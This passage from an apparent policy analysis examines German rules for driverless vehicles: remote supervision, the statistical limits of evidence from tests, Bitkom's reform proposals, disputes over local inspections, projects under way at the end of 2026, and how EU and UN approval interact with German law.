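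In a test, the person on site can take over before the vehicle asks for help, which a remote supervisor cannot do. A successful test therefore shows that the vehicle and the person on site can drive safely together, but it provides little evidence on whether the vehicle could have managed with a remote supervisor instead.

A developer could learn more by letting a second person in a control room answer the requests while the first stays on board as a backup. Suppose ten vehicles each run ten hours a day and ask for help every two hours. They would send 50 requests a day, or 3,000 in 60 days. If the control room answered every one in time, the "rule of three" would put the true rate of late answers below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the requests are independent and that regular operation resembles the test. Both assumptions would fail in a power cut, and people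 may also answer faster when they know they are being monitored.

### Should tests be possible without anyone on board?

Bitkom wants to change the rule that an employee must be in the vehicle, in two steps. First, a vehicle with an operating permit could drive without anyone on board while the holder waits for the area approval. Later, developers could run driverless tests for a limited group of users under the test permit itself. Bitkom argues that people behave differently when no employee is in the vehicle, and that companies cannot prepare for this as long as one has to be there. It also wants to open tests to passengers who have not registered, since registration keeps many kinds of people away.

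The argument is strong for supervision, because the missing evidence concerns the situation that the test permit excludes. The first step is also fairly cautious, because the KBA has already examined the vehicle. But nobody would yet have checked the radio coverage, the control room or the local roads. An authority could reasonably ask for the proof of deactivation before such a test, even if the rest of the area approval takes longer.

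The second step is riskier because the KBA may exempt a test vehicle from the requirements of section 1e, including those on stopping by itself. When the KBA grants such an exemption, a person on site is the main protection. Driverless tests would need a list of requirements that the KBA may not waive, starting with the minimal risk condition.

The present rules already offer a narrower option. An authority can approve an area but temporarily forbid the transport of passengers and goods. The holder can then run empty vehicles with remote supervision and, once the results are good, lift the restriction with the authority's agreement. These runs can start only after all the paperwork is done, which is later than Bitkom would like, and the holder learns nothing about passengers from them.

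### The dispute over double checks

Bitkom also complains that local authorities can pay experts to re-examine abilities that the KBA has already approved. It wants to limit the authorities to checking whether the infrastructure is suitable, and to delete the requirement that the vehicle not considerably increase the local risk. In the longer run, it would like the KBA to approve the operating areas as well.

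Dirk Stenkamp, president of the inspection industry's association TÜV-Verband, disagrees. He argues in nex24's *Autonomes Fahren: Erster Level-4-TÜV-Test in Berlin* (2026) that experts must assess a system for the place where it will run, because traffic lights, signals and road layouts vary from city to city. His members would be paid for these assessments, but the point about local differences still holds, for example when a vehicle encounters a tram signal it has not encountered before.

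In June 2026, the association presented a trial of its method. EDGAR, a research car of the Technical University of Munich, drove a route through Berlin three times while three teams of inspectors rated it independently. They based the driving tasks on guidance the ministry had published for assessing operating areas. The preliminary results were positive, but the drive was meant to test the method and did not lead to an approval. Three runs along one route would be far too few to estimate how often the car makes a dangerous mistake.

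Bitkom's proposal is also inconsistent. Bitkom praises the local risk requirement for accepting that some risk is unavoidable and asks for the same approach in the KBA's permit, but a few pages later it proposes deleting the requirement on the grounds that it repeats the KBA's check. The two checks also differ in subject, because the KBA assesses the vehicle and the local authority assesses its operation on particular streets.

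Bitkom has suggested a digital platform through which the KBA would share its results. This could avoid wasting money on repeating braking tests that the KBA has already accepted, and let local experts concentrate on local conditions. Their check should include supervision, because the KBA's permit does not cover the holder's staff or the radio coverage on a particular street.

The same applies to Bitkom's proposed shortcut for adding adjoining streets. Although a full new examination seems excessive if the vehicle already has permission for that type of road, the new street may have no reception or be so far from the depot that a recovery crew needs an extra 20 minutes.

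### What was running at the end of 2026

The reported road projects still had a person in the vehicle or on site, and it is unclear whether any vehicle held a full operating permit for ordinary city traffic. In February, Bitkom described the move from testing to regular operation as stalled. Hauslbauer (2026), a researcher at the Institute of Transport Research, called it imminent in a slide presentation, which also implies that regular operation had not begun.

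Bosch and Mercedes-Benz's driverless parking system, which operates in a car park rather than on the street, is an exception. In November 2022, the companies announced that the KBA had approved it for commercial use at Stuttgart Airport. Drivers leave the car at a drop-off point, and sensors in the building help it find its space. The car moves slowly through a building equipped for it, so the system offers little evidence about supervising a shuttle in traffic.

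The largest passenger test described here is in Hamburg. Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA opened its self-driving ID. Buzz vans to selected, registered users in July 2026, according to ecomento's *Moia startet in Hamburg Testbetrieb mit Fahrgästen* (2026). The rides are free, cover parts of three districts and have a safety driver. By early December, more than 1,000 people could book them, according to Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*. The city's transport company Hochbahn is testing shuttles made by Holon, also with safety drivers, and plans to let its employees ride from January 2027. Each test uses ten vehicles.

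Other developers hold test permits but don't offer a service. The supplier ZF received one for the whole country in 2025, whereas earlier permits had covered only particular routes or city areas, according to electrive's *ZF erhält bundesweite Erprobungsgenehmigung für Level 4* (2025). Augsburg's technical university received a permit in February 2026 for speeds up to 60 km/h, excluding motorways. Presse Augsburg's *Bundesweite Premiere für die Technische Hochschule Augsburg* describes this as driving without a driver, but adds that a technical supervisor must monitor the trips. In Berlin, the company Motor AI drives with a person behind the wheel and hopes to be allowed to drive without one the following year, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Selbstfahrende Autos rollen durch Berlin-Mitte*.

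Uber and the Chinese developer Momenta announced in September 2025 that they would begin tests in Munich in 2026. The American robotaxi company Waymo also has plans for the city. Neither announcement is an approval, and under a test permit both would need a supervisor on site. Volkswagen intends to start series production of the self-driving ID. Buzz in Hanover in 2027, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026). Production can start before any holder has an approved area for the vans.

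Earlier plans have slipped. MOIA wanted to carry passengers from mid-2025, and a spokesman says it did, though the rides were not open to the public. Hamburg's transport authority spoke in 2023 of up to 10,000 autonomous vehicles by 2030 and now expects only a few hundred, according to a newspaper report cited in dpa-AFX's *VW-Tochtergesellschaft Moia bietet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen an* (2026).

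News of KBA approvals can also mislead, because some are for systems that still need a driver. In November 2026, Mercedes-Benz announced approval for a Level 2 system, which has no technical supervisor. It steers from door to door, even through city traffic, but the driver must watch the road throughout, as *Mercedes-Benz becomes first carmaker to get regulatory approval for Level 2 point-to-point* (2026) explains.

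### The evaluation under section 1l

Section 1l requires the transport ministry to evaluate the rules scientifically after the end of 2023 and report to the Bundestag. The evaluation is meant to cover data protection, the lessons from tests and the rules' effects on the development of autonomous driving. Its findings are unclear. In its February 2026 proposals, Bitkom calls for using an upcoming evaluation of passenger transport law but does not mention this one.

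It could hardly have found much about remote supervision, because the people supervising the tests had to be on site. The test data do include the number and times of maneuver releases, but the ordinance requires the KBA to delete its test data no later than the end of the evaluation. Unless someone keeps at least the summary figures, a later study will be unable to compare regular operation with the tests that preceded it.

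### What EU and UN approval leave to German law

An EU type approval under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 can now replace the KBA's operating permit. When the EU adopted the procedure in 2022, it covered only small series. The regulation defines a "remote intervention operator". Like the technical supervisor in Germany, this person does not drive, but may, for example, confirm a maneuver that the stationary vehicle proposes or ask the vehicle to begin a minimal risk maneuver.

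The main difference is that the EU rules provide for a remote operator only if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one, whereas German law always requires a technical supervisor. A vehicle designed to work without remote help could therefore obtain EU approval and still need extra equipment for German roads. The EU rules also allow the remote operator to ask a vehicle that has stopped itself to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever abilities it has left. In Germany, if a defect caused the stop, someone has to drive the vehicle manually or remove it.

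The regulation leaves the vehicles' operation in traffic to member states, so Germany still decides who may be a supervisor, where the vehicles may run, what data the holder stores and who pays after an accident. It could also set a time limit for the supervisor's answer but has not done so.

Under the 2026 amendment, the Act now accepts EU type approval, but the ordinance still requires holders to submit an operating permit from the KBA, or a foreign permit that the KBA has recognized as equivalent, when they apply for an area. The registration rules refer to the same permit. The Act takes precedence, so an authority should accept the EU approval, but it would be wise for a holder to have the authority confirm this before ordering the vehicles.

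In February 2026, Bitkom described a UN regulation on automated driving systems as forthcoming. It expected the regulation to require the absence of unreasonable risk, a more realistic standard than the German requirement that operation endanger nobody. Such regulations govern vehicle approval and can require a camera link or a way to call for help, but they do not cover control room staffing. A vehicle with UN approval would still need a technical supervisor and an approved operating area under German law.
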